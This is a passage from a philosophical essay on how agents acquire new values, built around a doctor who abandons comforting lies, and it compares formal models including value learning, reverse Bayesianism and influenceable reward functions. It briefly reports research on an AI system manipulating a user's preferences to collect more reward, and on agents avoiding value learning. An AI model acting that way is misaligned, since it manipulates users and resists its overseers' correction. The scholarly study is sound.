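The patient's complaint was really about who made the decisions. Suppose the doctor has never considered that patients' control over their own lives might matter for its own sake, so that idea starts with a probability of zero. Even if the idea would make this complaint 90% likely, zero times 0.9 is still zero, and no number of complaints will change that.

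She will also draw the wrong lesson. Honesty predicts the complaint better than comfort does, so she becomes more confident in honesty and stops lying to her patients. But she may still book a man's operation before telling him, because honesty only requires her to tell him about it truthfully. If he objects, she will probably conclude that she should have told him sooner.

An obvious remedy is to leave nothing off the list. If the doctor had given control a starting probability of just 0.001, it would overtake honesty after fifteen such complaints. *Value learning* describes Dewey's agent as considering all possible utility functions, which no person or actual machine could do. It compares the agent with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends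 AIXI to a wider class of utility functions. It addresses how to value a history when some hypotheses predict only its beginning, but not how an agent could learn what to value.

### Listing a value and holding it

Such an agent can learn only standards that were on its starting list. It always aims to do whatever the correct function recommends, so the prior-value claim is true of it in the sense that every standard it adopts is an instance of that aim. But the aim is much like the wish to do right, whatever that turns out to be, and explains as little about why the doctor moved from comfort to honesty. Her assumptions about when patients complain, represented by the numbers 0.2 and 0.6, explain that change.

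Listing a possible value is also different from holding it. If the doctor gave a one-in-a-million chance to the sanatorium founder's doctrine that comforting the sick is wrong, she would hardly count as valuing harshness. A candidate this unlikely would have almost no effect on her decisions. Even with a probability of 0.001, control could change her averages by at most a hundredth of a point on a ten-point scale.

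A defender can reply that honesty was different because it started with a probability of 0.3. It raised the average for telling from 4 to 5.8, so the doctor was already using it in her decisions, and someone who wavers between two values may well hold both to some degree. But a person can also act on a view she doesn't share in case it is right, as when a host who sees nothing wrong with meat serves a vegetarian dinner. The probabilities don't distinguish this host from someone who already cares a little about animals.

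Honesty also fails the derivation test if the doctor's old value is comfort, because she would need the premise that honesty is what matters. Dewey's formula treats that premise as another fact about the world, but it is what she has to come to accept.

### Learning what the labels mean

Recent work on artificial agents also often starts from a list, though a less rigid one. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from labels for the values relevant to an activity. Their algorithms use people's behaviour, or their choices between pairs of options, to estimate what each value means in practice and how much weight each person gives it. Their model scores an outcome separately on each value and represents a person's overall judgment as a weighted sum of these scores. They tried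 the method on two simulated tasks, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's.

If we gave such a program the labels "comfort" and "honesty" and records of how doctors behave, it could not add a label for patients' control, but it could learn an unexpected meaning for "comfort". If the doctors it observed always asked patients how much they wanted to know, the program might give asking a high score for comfort. Whether the program has then learned a new value depends on whether we identify a value by its name or by what makes an act score well on it. The same question arose when the doctor, who already aimed to care for her patients, came to see letting them decide as part of care.

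People choose the labels, or another program extracts them from surveys, conversations or texts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat this as a separate step, and say they know of no proposal that solves the whole problem of value learning. They note that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. So a program that observed the doctor before 1960 would have had as much trouble as her friends telling whether she minded when people were steered.

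### When a known fact starts to matter

In *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), Dietrich and List give a general theory of how someone can start to count a fact she already knew, as the doctor did. They call a property of an option *motivationally salient* if the agent focuses on it in forming her preferences. The agent also has a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties. If *M* is the set of salient properties, then:

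*she likes x at least as much as y exactly when {properties in M that x has} ranks at least as high as {properties in M that y has}*

The set *M* can change, but the weighing relation stays fixed. For example, someone who used to choose food for its rich taste may choose it for its effect on her health after having gallstones.

Suppose the relevant properties in the doctor's case are that the patient stays calm and that the patient decides. The ulcer story keeps him calm, and telling him the truth lets him decide. While only calm is salient, only the ulcer story has anything in its favour, so the doctor prefers it. After the complaint, both properties are salient, and she prefers to tell the truth if her weighing relation ranks "decides" above "calm". A colleague with the opposite ranking could understand the complaint equally well and still prefer the ulcer story.

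Dietrich and List object to the alternative explanation that such changes come from learning new information. It would require the agent to have given every relevant possibility a probability above zero beforehand, so she could not have been unaware of any. Information also doesn't explain why people switch back and forth. A man fighting an addiction to alcohol may stay out of a bar because he expects wine's attractions to become salient inside, although he would learn nothing new about wine there.

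A defender of the prior-value claim can argue that if the weighing relation ranked "decides" above "calm" before the patient complained, the doctor may have valued patients' decisions all along. This depends on what the relation represents. Dietrich and List allow that it may represent her judgments about which combinations of properties are better, which would support the defender. On their thinnest interpretation, it is only a disposition to prefer certain options if certain properties become salient. A childless man may be disposed to love a daughter if he ever has one, but he doesn't love her yet. Likewise, the doctor may have been disposed to care about patients' decisions before she cared about them.

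Dietrich and List also describe a way to treat preferences as stable. In this description, the agent's fundamental preferences are about options *as she perceives them*, and only her perception changes. Her new preference is then an application of an old one, much as in Stigler and Becker's account of tastes. The formula is the same in both descriptions, and Dietrich and List think psychology may have to decide between them.

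Dietrich and List have an answer to the worry that their theory could fit any behaviour. If we add the hypothesis that at most three properties are salient at once, for example, an agent can sort her options into no more than eight ranks, since each option either has or lacks each property. An agent who made finer distinctions would refute the theory combined with that hypothesis. But the theory does not explain why the patient's complaint made his deciding salient when the doctor's knowledge of the facts had not. Dietrich and List leave that question to psychology, and they don't explain how people get their weighing relations.

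### Adding possibilities to the list

Sometimes people learn of a possibility they had never considered. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) gives the example of syphilis. Europeans had long known that sex could transmit diseases, but they could not have included syphilis when weighing the risks before it reached Europe. Bayes's rule doesn't cover this kind of learning, because under the rule new information can only rule out possibilities that the agent has already considered.

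Karni and Vierø represent each possibility as a *state*, which specifies the consequence that each act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states, since each act could have either consequence. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine. If she instead discovers a third act, there are eight, because each old state splits in two.

The new states need some probability, which must come from the old ones. Karni and Vierø show that, on their assumptions, the agent takes it from the old states in proportion to their probabilities, so a state that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely. They call this *reverse Bayesianism*. The agent's ranking of gambles over the old consequences also stays the same.

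Their theory is about what could happen, not what matters, but we can apply the same rule to the doctor's list. Suppose the patient's complaint makes her think of control for the first time, and she gives it a probability of 0.1. Comfort falls from 0.7 to 0.63 and honesty from 0.3 to 0.27, so their ratio is still seven to three. She can then treat the complaint as evidence too. If the complaint has a probability of 0.9 given that control is what matters, the probability of control rises to about 0.24. The complaint has added a value to her list and given her some reason to believe in it, which no complaint could do in the simpler model.

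However, the result depends heavily on the initial 0.1. If she had given control 0.5 when she first thought of it, it would have risen to about 0.74. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of new possibilities, and compare this with ordinary Bayesian theory, which doesn't predict an agent's starting probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but the theory still leaves out how seriously the doctor should take a new idea.

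In their own model, the agent must also decide how good or bad a new consequence is. Her old preferences remain, but they don't determine where it ranks. The mathematics therefore allows an evaluation that doesn't follow from any earlier one. It doesn't show that people make such evaluations, since a European who heard about syphilis could work out how bad it was from an existing dislike of pain and death. We started by asking whether the doctor could similarly work out from her old values how bad it is to take over someone's decisions.

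Keeping the old ratios sometimes seems too restrictive. Once the doctor takes patients' control seriously, she might conclude that comfort can't be all that matters and drop that candidate. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theory so that discovering a new consequence can rule out states the agent used to think possible.

People can also expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents who assign a probability to discovering unknown consequences and a utility to consequences they can't describe. A doctor like this might say that something is probably wrong with how she treats patients, without knowing what. That expectation could make her more willing to listen. But it isn't a general value that includes her new standard, because it would have fitted just as well if she had discovered that she was wasting bandages.

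### Values that change under influence

In all these models, something about the agent's evaluations stays fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the evaluations change. They wanted to know whose preferences an AI system should satisfy if it can influence what people want. In their model, a person can be in different *cognitive states*, which include the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function for scoring what happens, and a *transition function* gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each action.

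In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his original state he never wants to see them, and he scores the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into someone who enjoys them, and he scores each one after that +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it expects to show him at least three. A system that judges everything by Bob's original state won't show him any.

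If we replace Bob with the doctor and the AI system with her patient, the patient's complaint moves the doctor from a state in which she scores the ulcer story highly to one in which she condemns it. Whoever writes the model has to include both states, but the doctor needn't ever have thought of the second. She can therefore adopt a standard to which she had never assigned any probability. The prior-value claim is false of such an agent if the new reward function is unrelated to the old one.

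The model allows this because it leaves out most of what we wanted to understand. The transition function might assign a probability of 0.3 to a complaint changing doctors like her, but it would represent a blow to the head in the same way. The set of states and the transition function stay fixed, and nothing in the model explains why a complaint leads to one state rather than another or shows whether the doctor had a reason to change.

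Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics used for Bob's case can describe a story in which the influence seems desirable. A model of the doctor could likewise have exactly the same structure as a model of the recruit at the sanatorium, so we need something outside the model to tell whether a change is legitimate.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for judging influence and finds that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious. The change in the doctor's values after talking with her patient would count as a loss by her original values and a gain by her final ones. One rule the paper proposes requires that influence be better than doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. If the doctor's original values count telling as cruel, this rule could require the patient to say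 nothing.

An agent's present values can help explain why it acquires new ones, but they can also give it a motive to avoid learning them. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studies when this happens to artificial agents and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. The doctor could have had the same motive. If she had foreseen that hearing her patient out would lead her to tell frightened people that they were dying, her concern for their comfort would have given her a reason to end the conversation early.

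### Whether limited agents must change their values

Nora Ammann, a researcher in AI alignment, argues that agents like us could not keep the same values even if we wanted to. She distinguishes three kinds of change:

- In value *replacement*, a new value takes the place of an old one about the same matter. Anna used to eat meat, but changes her mind about the moral importance of animals and becomes a vegetarian.
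- In value *development*, a person gains a value without losing any. Bob has always valued courage and comes to value compassion as well.
- In value *refinement*, a person adopts a more detailed version of a value. Clara used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

The doctor's change was replacement if she gave up the view that comfort should decide what patients hear, development if she kept caring about comfort and began to care about patients' decisions too, and refinement if she now counts letting them decide as part of caring for them. A defender of the prior-value claim would prefer to call it refinement, because Clara's new standard is still a standard of honesty.

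Ammann counts refinement as genuine change only if it could have gone another way. Clara might instead have come to think that honesty depends on telling the truth willingly. If her new standard had been inevitable, we could say that a hidden value had merely unfolded. In another of Ammann's examples, a child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace. Some hidden fact about the child might determine which view she adopts, but unless we can say what that fact is, assuming it exists doesn't help us predict anything. If her later experience determines it, her early hatred of violence didn't determine the value she ended up with.

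Ammann argues that values must sometimes change because our minds are limited. Nobody is born knowing every situation they might face, and the world keeps producing new ones. When people meet a situation they have never considered, they have no attitude towards it yet. They have to form one to act well, and Ammann thinks that at least sometimes this means changing their values.

This does not by itself refute the prior-value claim, because a new situation does not always require a new value. A person who hates cruelty but has never heard of cockfighting can condemn it the first time she sees it without any change in her values. Ammann replies that if all our values were there from the start, our picture of the world would already have to contain everything we will ever care about. That requirement seems too strong, since a person can apply a general value to things she had never imagined.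 Ammann's argument is more convincing where an existing value allows more than one answer, as it did for the child who hated violence.

The doctor had been telling ulcer stories for years, so her situation wasn't new, but limited minds overlook things in familiar situations too. Each time, there was more to notice than she could have judged, including the patient's expression, his wife's silence, the plans he mentioned and the fact that she was deciding for him. She judged a few of these and let the rest pass. When the patient complained, she had to take some attitude towards having decided for him. Her limits explain why she didn't already have one, but not why she came to think he was right.
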